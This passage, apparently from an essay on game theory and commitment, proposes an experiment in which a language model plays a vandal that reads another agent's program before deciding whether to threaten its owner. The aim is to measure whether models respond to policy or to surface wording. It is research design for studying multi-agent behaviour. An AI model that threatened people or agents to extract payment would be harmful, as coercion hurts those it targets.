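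None of the tournaments or experiments above included a threat. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and games with shared payoffs. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing a defector by defecting in return raises the punisher's payoff from 0 to 1, whereas the vandal loses 1 by smashing the window. An agent that plays Tit for Tat well might never carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff, and might or might not give in to a threat.

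In a simple test, a language model could play the vandal and read the car owner's program before deciding whether to threaten her. Some owners' programs would pay and others would refuse, but their text would differ as little as possible. A model that threatens payers and leaves refusers alone is responding to policy. If it threatens both equally often, refusing offers no protection against it. The experimenters could then rewrite a refusing program without changing what it does. If the model now threatens that program's owner more often, it is responding to the way the code is written.

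Such a test would also measure how many threateners ignore their target's policy and how accurately the rest can read it, which are the two numbers the countess needed. It would have to use different models for the two roles as well as copies of the same model, because a model may predict its own copy much better than it predicts a different model.
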